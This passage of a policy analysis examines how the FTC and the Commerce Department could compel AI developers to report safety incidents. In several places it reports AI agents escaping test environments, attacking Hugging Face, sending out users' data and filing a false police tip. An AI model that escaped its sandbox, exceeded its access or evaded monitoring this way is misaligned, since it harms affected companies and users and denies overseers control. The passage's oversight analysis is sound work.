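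A narrower study took about a quarter as long. In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and to Anthropic and OpenAI, about the three cloud companies' investments in the two AI developers. A year later, FTC staff reported that the cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of revenue, some control or consultation rights, and access to sensitive technical and business information (FTC, 2025). The developers had also committed to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services. The study is somewhat encouraging for officials interested in compute, because Anthropic and OpenAI have already answered compulsory questions about who supplies their computing power and on what terms.

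The study of surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set a price for each customer, was even faster. The FTC ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools to explain them, and staff published early findings in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Ferguson, then a commissioner, and his colleague Melissa Holyoak dissented from the early release, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study*. Both had voted for the study. Publishing partial findings can mislead readers and give companies a reason to distrust the process, but waiting risks a new majority dropping the study before it is finished.

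In this case the FTC kept pursuing the subject after the change of administration. In August 2026, under Ferguson's chairmanship, it asked for comments on a proposed policy for enforcing the law against personalized pricing, as Alston & Bird (2026) reported. On 28 October the FTC (2026) announced a new study, this time of companies that set prices for the public. James's *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (2026) listed the recipients of the orders as Delta, United, JetBlue, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Orders 9 Companies to Explain Personalized Pricing* (2026) reported the 2–0 vote.

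The FTC asked the nine companies whether the price of the same product varies from person to person. Ride-share and delivery firms also had to document the "inputs, tools and procedures" behind drivers' pay. Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, quoted the agency's description of prices based on "analysis of personal data by superintelligence algorithms", so the FTC was already using the vocabulary of the September executive order in its announcements. The FTC's study shows that the current Commission is willing to order companies to explain how their algorithms work, at least where consumers' money is at stake.

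### The chatbot order, question by question

The FTC's chatbot study is the closest precedent for a special report on AI safety. The agency sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders defined a companion product as a program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support or professional advice. This definition covers both ChatGPT and products sold as virtual friends. Each order had 23 questions, most covering the period since January 2022.

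| Questions | What each company had to supply |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Who prepared the answers; corporate structure, owners and earnings; how many staff work on safety, ethics, testing and engagement; websites and apps |
| 7–8 | Every product and version, including planned ones; prices, age limits and sources of revenue; the most popular characters; monthly users and time spent, by age group |
| 9 | Public claims about features, accuracy and risks, with samples of what the chatbots told users on those subjects |
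| 10 | Decisions about sexual conversations, and how common they were with minors |
| 11 | The underlying AI models, their training data, and how the company tested them and its products before release |
| 12 | Each assessment of possible harm before a release |
| 13–14 | Monitoring after release, and the safeguards that the company tried, adopted or removed |
| 15–16 | Rules and their enforcement, with details of each harmful output; age checks |
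| 17 | Complaints by month and topic, and concerns raised by staff |
| 18–21 | Measurements of users' behaviour, research on harm, parental controls and minors' use |
| 22–23 | Handling of personal data; any other documents used to prepare the answers |

Questions 11 and 12 come close to a request for evaluation records. A company that built its own model had to describe how it trained, audited and red-teamed it (attacked it on purpose to find its weaknesses). For every assessment of harm, the company had to give the product version, the harms it looked for, and the measurements and thresholds it used. It also had to list the safeguards it considered, explain why it rejected any of them, and give the job title of the person who approved the release. An official could, with few changes, ask the same questions about hacking ability or escapes from a test environment.

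For the assessments, however, the FTC asked only for "Documents sufficient to show" the answer, which lets a company choose a few papers that prove the point and leave out raw outputs that a summary makes unnecessary. The FTC used much stronger wording in question 17, where it demanded *all* complaints in certain categories, with names removed, and all documents about concerns that employees or contractors had raised. Holyoak had reason to care about the second category because she was troubled by reports that companies' own employees might have warned them against releasing the chatbots without better protection for children (The Washington Times, 2025).

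Question 15 required a small incident log giving, for each output that a company had linked to a harm, the date, the user's age group, the type of harm and what the company did about it. The order defines harm, or "negative impact", as any actual *or potential* adverse effect, which covers some near-misses. But companies only had to list outputs that they themselves had linked to a harm, so a company that had never checked its logs would have had little to list.

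This order would mostly not cover breakouts. It defines an "output" as something a product communicates to a user, and a user as a person in the United States. An agent that breaks into another company's server during an internal test has no user in that sense. A company might describe the test in its answer to Question 11, but nothing in the order clearly requires the company to report what went wrong. To cover breakouts, the FTC would have to replace those definitions and explicitly include unreleased models.

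Another gap is that the FTC told recipients not to seek information from separately incorporated subsidiaries unless they already had access to it. Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, so on a strict reading Alphabet did not have to ask Google for records that it could not already see. The 14-day rule partly closes this gap, since Alphabet would have to say who held the records, and the FTC could then send that company a separate order. Addressing the original order to the subsidiary that trains the models would be simpler.

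The answers were due in late October 2025 unless staff gave extensions. As of early December 2026, almost 15 months after it sent the orders, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings. That delay is not unusual by the standard of the social media study, but it means that the most detailed compulsory answers on AI testing have so far informed only the agency.

### What a developer would object to

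The commissioners who approved the chatbot study promised in their resolution to give AI "the room to innovate", and Ferguson spoke of keeping the United States ahead. A special report order fits that aim better than a rule would, because a company can answer every question without changing its product. The company still has to pay for lawyers and engineers' time, and the engineers who can explain an incident are often the ones fixing its cause. Staff can reduce the burden by asking for existing records before new analysis. Recipients of the chatbot order could also refer staff to answers they had given in an earlier study or investigation instead of repeating them.

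A better objection is that AI breakouts are a national security problem and the FTC is a consumer agency. A court would compare the questions with the agency's general purpose in asking them, so a resolution limited to foreign hackers or military risk might fail. A resolution about the security of people's data would be much safer, and it would cover Claude's bulk download of a real company's user data. The FTC has brought data security cases against companies for more than twenty years. Developers also make public claims about how carefully they test, and the FTC's job includes investigating whether such claims mislead customers.

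The timing of reports would cause more legal trouble. None of the five recent studies required a company to report future events as they happened. The FTC could try to order a special report within, say, three days of every control incident, relying on the fact that the statute does not define "special". The company would then have a stronger version of the argument that failed in 1978, because a permanent duty triggered by events looks more like a regulation than a yearly form does. Quarterly reports would be safer for the FTC and would cover every incident the company had recognised, though some would arrive up to three months late.

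## Investigating a company with civil investigative demands

The 1980 act that curbed the Line of Business program also gave the FTC the power to issue civil investigative demands. Businesses had complained that the agency's consumer lawyers sent sweeping subpoenas without explaining what they suspected, so Congress required every demand to state the conduct under investigation and the law it may have violated. That requirement, now in the U.S. Code's *Civil investigative demands*, is the main legal difference between a demand and a special report order, which the FTC can send without suspecting a violation.

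The FTC needs only reason to believe that the recipient has information relevant to a possible unfair or deceptive practice or antitrust violation. It does not need evidence that the recipient broke the law, and the suspect can be someone else. The FTC can also send a demand to any legal entity, including a nonprofit, so METR could not use the defense that it might raise against a special report order.

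Investigations often start from public information. ACC Docket's *When the Agency Comes Knocking*, a guide for company lawyers, lists legislative hearings, government reports, pending lawsuits and whistleblowers among the triggers. A developer's own incident report could also trigger one. The FTC can then require documents, physical items, written answers, oral testimony or any combination.

### From resolution to courtroom

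FTC staff normally need a resolution from the commissioners before they can compel a company to provide information, as the National Law Review's *FTC Authorizes Compulsory Process for AI Investigations* explains, and a commissioner must sign each demand. In November 2023 the commissioners voted 3–0 to approve such demands in advance for AI investigations, the first time they had done so. Their omnibus resolution covers nonpublic investigations of products and services that use AI or claim to detect it. The resolution lasts ten years, according to Proskauer's *New FTC Resolution Confirms Commission's Intent to Regulate AI*, so unless the Commission rescinds it, staff can send demands to a frontier developer until November 2033 with one commissioner's signature on each and no new vote. A developer might argue that a model still under test is not yet a product or service, but the FTC could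 answer that the company sells products built on closely related models.

Even with the resolution, the FTC must tell each recipient what it suspects. In 2018 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a demand from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose statute has matching wording. The bureau had told the company Public Data that it was investigating unlawful practices connected with public records. The court found that this did not identify the conduct under investigation, according to the opinion on FindLaw. A demand about "unsafe AI practices" could fail in the same way, but one about false claims that a company's test environments were isolated probably would not.

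The FTC can deliver a demand by hand or by registered or certified mail. Within 14 days of receiving it, the company's lawyers must meet FTC staff to discuss how it will comply. FTC officials can drop questions, extend deadlines or accept documents in batches. A company that still objects can petition the Commission to limit or quash the demand, normally within 20 days of service, but it can raise only the objections it raised at the meeting. While the commissioners consider the petition, the company must answer the parts it did not dispute.

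The commissioners rarely grant these petitions. After a denial, the company can still refuse to comply until the FTC obtains a court order. The company usually cannot sue first, although in 2025 a judge blocked a demand to the watchdog group Media Matters because it was probably retaliation for the group's speech.

### The October 2026 demands

The FTC opened its current investigation in the summer of 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. An official confirmed it on 30 September, the day after companies signed the White House accord. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the investigation covered METR as well as the laboratories. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* called it the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. The agency was careful to present the investigation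 as compatible with the administration's support for the industry. Constantin (2026), in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*, introduced the story with the quotation "We're not telling them to stop."

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. An unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, said the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguarding practices, marketing materials, and records of privacy policies. The source said the agency also planned to make leading executives testify about their products and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* but declined to say more. OpenAI promised to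 "engage constructively with the FTC". Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, found no statement from Anthropic.

Within two weeks, the agency moved on to testimony, sending demands to Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its stock market debut to investors, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies, whom they did not name, had received similar demands. Anthropic had already warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that they should expect the company to receive a disproportionate share of the government's scrutiny.

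No petition, narrowing, settlement or complaint had become public by early December. The absence of a petition is the most informative of these, because the FTC publishes petitions and its rulings on them, apart from confidential material. The usual 20 days to file would have ended around 3 November, so either the companies chose not to file or staff gave them more time. Staff can narrow a demand by private letter, and the two developers may well be answering a shorter version. The promised demands to outside organisations had not become public either.

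Analysing the documents will also be difficult. The FTC's technology office was recruiting for the investigation in September, according to 杨's *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度*, a Chinese summary of a New York Post report. Some of the technologists hired under the previous chair had lost their jobs. Lawyers can handle marketing claims without much help, but reviewing hundreds of thousands of agent transcripts requires people who can recognise a breakout in a log.

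### What came of the 2023 inquiry

OpenAI had received a demand from the FTC before, in July 2023, when the agency began investigating whether the company had engaged in "unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices", as CoinGeek reported. The public learned the details because The Washington Post obtained the 20-page demand. The FTC asked about false statements that ChatGPT had made about real people, and about a bug that had shown some users fragments of other people's chat histories and payment details. It also asked how OpenAI assessed risks before releasing a model.

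More than three years later, the FTC does not appear to have announced a complaint, a settlement or the end of the inquiry. Outsiders cannot tell whether staff found nothing unlawful, ran out of time or lost interest when the administration changed. Before most of today's models existed, the FTC may have learned a good deal about OpenAI's testing, but none of that information helped researchers, customers or other developers.

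An investigation that ends in a settlement can achieve much more. The FTC usually settles consumer cases through orders that last 20 years, and in data security cases it often requires regular outside assessments. Its 2019 order against Facebook also requires the company to report, within 30 days of discovery, any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users. A similar clause about control incidents would require one developer to report them for as long as the order lasted, and it would have a firmer legal basis than a special report order triggered by events. But a developer would probably accept such terms only if the FTC had a strong case, and the case has to concern consumers.

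### Connecting a breakout to consumers

A practice is legally unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits elsewhere. An incident that OpenAI reported in September 2026 fits this test fairly well. The company said its agents had sent data from internal systems to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that some of the images were still public when journalists wrote about them.

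Most breakouts fit the consumer injury standard poorly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face damaged a business, which might count as a consumer only if the FTC takes a broad view. The visa applications and the Philadelphia tip wasted government offices' time. Near-misses hurt nobody. The FTC has long accepted that a significant risk of concrete harm can be enough, but it cannot rely on speculation. An investigator who asked only about consumer injury could miss a model that repeatedly tried and failed to escape.

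Another difficulty is that a developer's lawyers would certainly quote Ferguson's 2024 dissent from an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. He thought the agency had not shown the injury that an unfairness claim requires, and the FTC threw out the settlement after he became chairman. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* traces how far his position had moved by September 2026, when he compared AI agents to tools and placed responsibility on whoever instructs them. The two positions are compatible, because Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI's own staff launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

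Deception gives the FTC an easier connection. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Brinsa argues that words such as "sandboxed", "isolated" and "monitored" could become testable claims when they appear in a sales presentation. On this argument, the FTC can ask for the record of an incident that hurt no customer, because the record helps to show whether the company's statement was true. For example, if a developer tells business customers that it tests every model in a sealed environment, transcripts showing that an unreleased model reached the internet would be direct evidence about the claim, even though no customer ever used that model.

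The FTC has applied the same reasoning to broken privacy policies since the late 1990s, so the argument is sound where a company has made a specific promise to customers. It is weaker for statements that only researchers read, and it fails for vague assurances that safety is a priority, which courts treat as ordinary sales talk. Zweifel-Keegan suggests that the FTC could also act if companies broke their commitments in the White House accord. That would be hard unless the companies repeated the commitments to customers, because they made them to the President and the text is general.

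Relying on promises also rewards companies that make fewer of them, because a developer that publishes a detailed safety policy gives investigators more statements to check. California's SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and prohibiting materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Those developers can still limit scrutiny by wording their frameworks cautiously.

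### Choosing a study or an investigation

| | Special report order | Civil investigative demand |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for asking | Any question about business conduct within the FTC's remit | A possible violation, which the demand must describe |
| Approval | Majority vote for a new study | A resolution, which already exists for AI, and one commissioner's signature |
| Recipients | For-profit businesses | Any person or organisation with relevant information |
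| Form of answer | Written reports and supporting documents | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony |
| Penalty for refusing | Daily fine after notice; court order | Court order, then contempt |
| What the public learns | Often a staff report | Usually nothing unless the FTC brings or settles a case |

Testimony is the best reason to choose an investigation. Documents show that reviewers at Anthropic dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, but only the reviewers can explain why. A lawyer questioning them under oath can follow up an evasive answer immediately, whereas a written questionnaire would need another round of letters. Internal messages are also valuable because they can reveal when a company first doubted an explanation it was still giving in public.

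An investigation also protects evidence. In its standard instructions, the FTC tells recipients to suspend routine deletion, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime. State laws largely allow developers to discard the logs behind an incident report, so some transcripts may survive only because of a demand. The Paperwork Reduction Act exempts these demands from clearance, so staff can send them promptly.

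The drawback is that people put less in writing when they expect an investigator to read it. Companies often have outside lawyers direct the inquiry into a data breach so that they can claim legal privilege over the findings, and AI developers could do the same after a breakout. There is little sign of this yet. Anthropic published further accounts of its models' misconduct in October, after the FTC confirmed the investigation, though a company about to sell shares has other reasons to disclose bad news.

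Demands to outside evaluators may do more damage. Evaluators such as METR see transcripts only because developers agree to show them. If the FTC starts getting developers' information from METR's files, a developer can protect itself by granting less access. FTC staff could reduce that risk by asking the developer for the underlying records first and the evaluator only for what is missing.

OpenAI and Anthropic would now see a special report order as part of the case against them, and their lawyers would draft the answers with that in mind. The FTC has not publicly confirmed sending civil investigative demands to Google, Meta or xAI. A study could still get reasonably frank answers from those three about testing and incidents if the agency sends its special report orders before any civil investigative demands.

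## Surveying developers as part of the defense industrial base

The Commerce Department would have to connect an AI breakout to national defense. That is easier than connecting it to consumers, as the FTC must, when the agents involved have been breaking into other organisations' computers. The department's power comes from Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the statute that authorizes industrial base surveys. It used this power in January 2024 to question AI developers about their most powerful models, then proposed to make the questions permanent, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind that plan. The power remained in force, though in early December 2026 it was days from expiring.

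### What Section 705 allows

Section 705 authorises the President to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including by requiring reports, inspecting records and premises, and taking sworn testimony. A 2012 executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security. The department set out this legal basis in its notice of a proposed AI rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

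The President can also require companies to keep records, so a Section 705 regulation could stop developers from deleting incident logs, which state laws mostly allow. The 2024 proposal did not use this power. That looks like an oversight now that Anthropic has found break-ins by its models by searching old transcripts.

Any demand for information must be necessary or appropriate to "the enforcement or the administration of" the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the act lets the President move government orders to the front of a company's queue and use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the production of essential goods. Congress has also specified that the information power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. An official therefore needs to name the study or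 the decision under the act that the answers would serve.

The act defines national defense broadly, to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, help for foreign countries' militaries and infrastructure, and any directly related activity. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure protection in 2003. An agent that broke into a power company would clearly threaten an activity the definition covers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face probably did too, because the government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector. The false murder tip to the Philadelphia police would be hard to fit within the definition.

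The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015) requires the bureau, before conducting a survey, to define its scope and purpose, check that both fit the act, and confirm that it cannot get adequate data from another authoritative source. A developer under FTC investigation might object that the FTC already holds its incident records. The objection would probably fail, because the data has to be available to the bureau and the FTC keeps its investigative files confidential.

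Universities and nonprofits such as METR also have to answer. Recipients cannot use a non-disclosure agreement to refuse, because the duty to answer overrides private contracts. This helps the bureau get information from evaluators and cloud providers, which usually promise developers confidentiality. The bureau can exempt an organisation that has no physical presence in the United States or has been in business for less than a year. A six-month-old laboratory founded by well-known researchers might therefore avoid a survey, however many chips it had bought.

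### How the bureau runs a survey

On 16 November 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced that it and the bureau would survey about 500 manufacturers on additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), officials want to know why qualifying a printed part for military use costs so much and takes so long. A manufacturer has to qualify the raw material, the machine's calibration, the software and the finished shape together, and the expense is hardest on small firms. The Pentagon plans to use the answers in its purchasing policy, common qualification standards and investment decisions.

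The survey is a useful precedent for AI because qualifying a part is a kind of evaluation, in which the manufacturer has to show that the part is reliable enough for its purpose. If the bureau can ask 500 manufacturers what obstacles they face in getting printed parts approved for military use, it can make a good case for asking developers how they test the models that the armed forces and their suppliers use.

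Surveys usually begin with a request from another agency, such as the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security or NASA. The bureau sends each company an electronic questionnaire and a letter explaining the study's aims. The questionnaire usually covers facilities, products, suppliers, customers, employment, finances and research, and the bureau adds questions specific to the industry. An authorised company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct. The bureau can extend the deadline, generally by no more than two weeks, but a company that asks for more time must work to the original deadline until the bureau replies.

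The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a response as noncompliant if a company gives only totals where the questionnaire called for specifics. If the bureau asked a developer to list every escape from a test environment, the developer could not simply reply that there had been fewer than ten. The FTC was more lenient about detail in its chatbot study.

If a company does not answer, the bureau can issue a subpoena, and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. General sentencing law probably raises the maximum fine for a company to $200,000, which would still be negligible for a frontier developer. The threat of prison is more serious because it applies to individuals, including the executive who decides not to reply.

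The bureau treats every response as confidential and can disclose one only if the under secretary in charge finds that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule risks the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. The public would probably learn less from a survey than from an FTC study, but a developer would have less reason to resist handing over raw outputs that contain working attacks.

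The bureau also tells recipients that their individual answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding, which might make developers with defense contracts more candid. But the Pentagon would find it awkward to cancel funding for a model because of an incident that its developer had disclosed only in the survey.

Answering a survey is modest work for most companies. In a notice about its standing paperwork clearance, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that each response would take 8 to 14 hours and allowed for 28,000 respondents, for a total of 308,000 hours a year.

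### The 2024 survey and the plan for quarterly reports

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to require continuing reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were highly capable, or easy to make highly capable, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and power.

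The bureau sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies that it had identified as developing such models or planning to. It does not appear to have published any findings, and in its later proposal it did not name the recipients or say how many there were. The survey still showed that the bureau could put compulsory questions to AI developers in under three months without writing a new rule.

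In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make the reporting permanent. A company would have had to report if it passed a numerical threshold or planned to pass one within six months.

| Activity | Proposed threshold | Approximate scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training any AI model | More than 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 chips running for 90 days |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations (in a separate survey) | 32 chips running for 90 days |
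| Acquiring or owning a computing cluster | More than 10²⁰ operations a second, with networking faster than 300 gigabits a second | 100,000 chips |

The last column assumes that chips have a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and reach 40% of it in training. At that 40% rate, a cluster just large enough to require reporting could complete a reportable training run in about 29 days. Biden's order had counted only clusters housed in a single data centre. The bureau dropped that condition, so a company could not have stayed below the threshold just by spreading its chips over neighbouring buildings.

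A developer that decided in March to start a qualifying training run in September would have had to email the bureau by 15 April, the next quarterly notification date. It would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, with 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and seven days to answer any request for clarification. After that it would have had to report every quarter for as long as it worked at this scale. Once it stopped, it would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

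The proposal committed the bureau to asking about four subjects:

- the company's training activities, and how it protected them from sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response;
- anything else that bore on the models' safety and reliability, or on risks to national security.

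These subjects were a minimum, so the bureau could also have requested transcripts. It explained that it wanted test results partly because of concerns about biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These concerns were much closer to what an AI safety researcher would ask about than anything in the FTC's chatbot order.

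The plan was weaker on incidents because it did not require a company to contact the bureau when one occurred. If a model had escaped from a test on 16 April, its developer would next have written to the bureau in mid-July and answered questions around mid-August. Even then, the developer might not have mentioned the escape. A good answer about testing should have included it, since the proposal's definition of red-teaming covered searches for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". But if a model had misbehaved while employees were using it for ordinary work, the bureau would have found out only if it had thought to ask.

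The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it expected the new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, at least 24 times as long as an ordinary survey takes but roughly a third of the time the FTC allowed for one Line of Business form. The estimate seems low, since a developer's lawyers and engineers could easily spend 333 hours on a single serious incident, and the bureau had not yet written its questions.

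### What became of the proposal

Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued a final rule, and none appears to have followed. The proposal would have added a Section 702.7 to the survey rules, but the text that the bureau publishes for recipients still ends at Section 702.6. The bureau does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal, but it would need to start again with a new one anyway, because the 2024 text was written to carry out the revoked order and its estimates of who would have to report are out of date.

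Neither Section 705 nor the 2012 delegation to the Commerce Department depends on Biden's order. While the act remains in force, the bureau could send developers another one-off survey without a new rule or executive order, as long as it had paperwork clearance. The obstacle is political, because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, would have to approve a step that resembles one President Trump cancelled.

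### Whether a capacity study can cover model safety

The legal dispute is whether the power to assess industrial capacity also lets the government require regular reports on the safety of AI models. The bureau argued in 2024 that it does. It said that companies making military equipment, satellites and security software already use AI and that better models will improve their products, so the government needs to know who is building those models and whether to encourage the development of more. The bureau wanted test results and security details because defense suppliers cannot rely on a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can sabotage. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities so that the government could judge whether defense companies needed investment to counter an enemy that had them.

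Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that the proposed reporting requirement was lawful but acknowledged that it was new. The government had mostly used Section 705 for one-off assessments that ended in a long report, including one of the AI industry in 1994. The proposed reports would have continued indefinitely and informed policy as it developed. But he found nothing in the act that prevents a continuing survey, and the definition of national defense extends well beyond weapons factories. He also quoted James Baker, a former federal judge, who wrote in 2021 that "Section 705 is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong". Baker nonetheless expected a fight if the government used it on AI companies.

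Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, opposed the proposal in its comment, arguing that the act is an emergency statute that the government should not use in ordinary times for purposes outside defense production. In 1992, after signing a renewal of the act, President George H. W. Bush similarly complained that collecting industrial data under Section 705 in peacetime would intrude on Americans' businesses.

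The emergency argument is a weak reading of the statute. Section 705 does not require an emergency, and the bureau routinely surveys industries in peacetime. Bullock notes that presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes not directly related to defense production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. The Trump administration has used it to increase mineral and energy production. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee approved a rewrite of the act that would let the government prioritise its orders only during declared emergencies. The rewrite does not place a similar limit on Section 705, and it would increase the fine for refusing to answer.

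A better objection is that the government may collect only information it needs to administer this particular act. Questions about how many chips a developer has, where they are and who supplies them easily meet this requirement, because they concern industrial capacity. Test results for a model that the Pentagon buys are nearly as easy to justify. Questions about an escape by an unreleased research model are harder, because no defense supplier uses that model. The bureau would have to argue that the escape is evidence about the reliability of the developer's other products, or about attacks that the industrial base must prepare for. Both arguments are reasonable, but the second would justify a survey about almost any risk from AI, and courts have become less willing to let agencies stretch old statutes that far.

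Requiring continuing reports seems less of a problem, because Section 705 refers to "reports" in the plural and lets the President act by regulation. The bureau also published its proposal and invited comments, so a developer could not have complained, as the manufacturers did in the Line of Business case, that the agency was making a rule without following rulemaking procedure.

The developers objected mainly to the details. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. Neither company disputed that the government could require the reports. Bullock therefore thought a lawsuit unlikely, since probably only a company subject to the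 rule could bring one. That was in 2024, when the companies were sharing similar information voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic are now answering FTC subpoenas, and their lawyers might give more scrutiny to a demand from another agency for the same incident records.

### When the power expires

Section 705 is in force as of 8 December 2026 but expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it. It is not among the few permanent sections of the act listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

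| Act in force until | How Congress set the date |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | An earlier renewal; the act then lapsed until November |
| 30 January 2026 | A law passed in November 2025 |
| 30 September 2026 | The annual defense bill, passed in December 2025 |
| 11 December 2026 | The stopgap funding law of September 2026 |

The third date comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The last date comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of part of the stopgap law. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that Congress passed the law by large majorities and the President signed it in early September. The bureau launched its additive manufacturing survey under Section 705 in November, so the final law appears to have kept the committee's clause.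 The draft also extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to 11 December, which supports Reuters' account that that act was still in force last month.

Congress is likely to extend Section 705 again. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would continue government funding until 19 March 2027. Changing the funding date would not by itself extend Section 705, because the September law extended the Defense Production Act in a separate clause. Congress would have to include another such clause in this bill or a different one.

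Members of Congress have proposed longer extensions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), drafted in June by a representative from Alabama, would have used this year's defense bill to extend the act to September 2031. The Financial Services Committee's rewrite of the act, approved 41–0, has the same end date and would raise the maximum fine under Section 705 from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also bar the government from using the section to obtain sensitive personal information, so a developer would probably have to remove strangers' data from its incident transcripts before handing them over. As of mid-August, the rewrite had no companion bill in the Senate.

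Congress has renewed parts of the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service, and has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. The autumn 2025 lapse was shorter than two months, but an earlier one ran from October 1990 to August 1991.

The law firm Haynes Boone's guide to the 2025 lapse, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, explains that agencies could no longer issue new priority contracts, but companies still had to carry out existing ones. In a similar lapse, the bureau could not start a new survey, and a company that had not yet answered a questionnaire could argue that it no longer had to. A company that had already willfully missed its deadline would probably still be liable, because federal law generally preserves penalties incurred before a temporary statute expires.

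An official planning a survey should therefore set the deadline for answers before the act expires. The problem is worse for a standing reporting order. If the 2024 proposal had become final, a developer could have skipped the report due on 15 October 2025, and an escape during the quarter it covered might have gone unreported until the next year.

### Compute records from export controls

The bureau can also get information about compute through export controls, which it administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a permanent law. A company that wants to export advanced chips to a restricted destination has to apply for a licence, stating the buyer, the user, the intended use and the quantity. The bureau can attach conditions to the licence, such as a duty to report deliveries or to say who is using the chips. A company that breaches a condition risks penalties and the loss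 of future licences, which matter more to a chipmaker than a $10,000 fine.

Exporters must also keep records of their transactions for five years and produce them when the bureau asks. These records can show where large numbers of chips went, even when the sale needed no licence. The 2018 act keeps licensing information confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

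Until recently, the controls applied mostly to the physical chip, so a Chinese developer could rent computing power from a data centre in another country without importing any hardware. The bureau addressed this with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To know whether it needs a licence, an operator has to find out who its customers are and how much computing power each rents. If the bureau also asks for those figures in licence applications, it will have data on rented compute that it could previously have obtained only by surveying operators.

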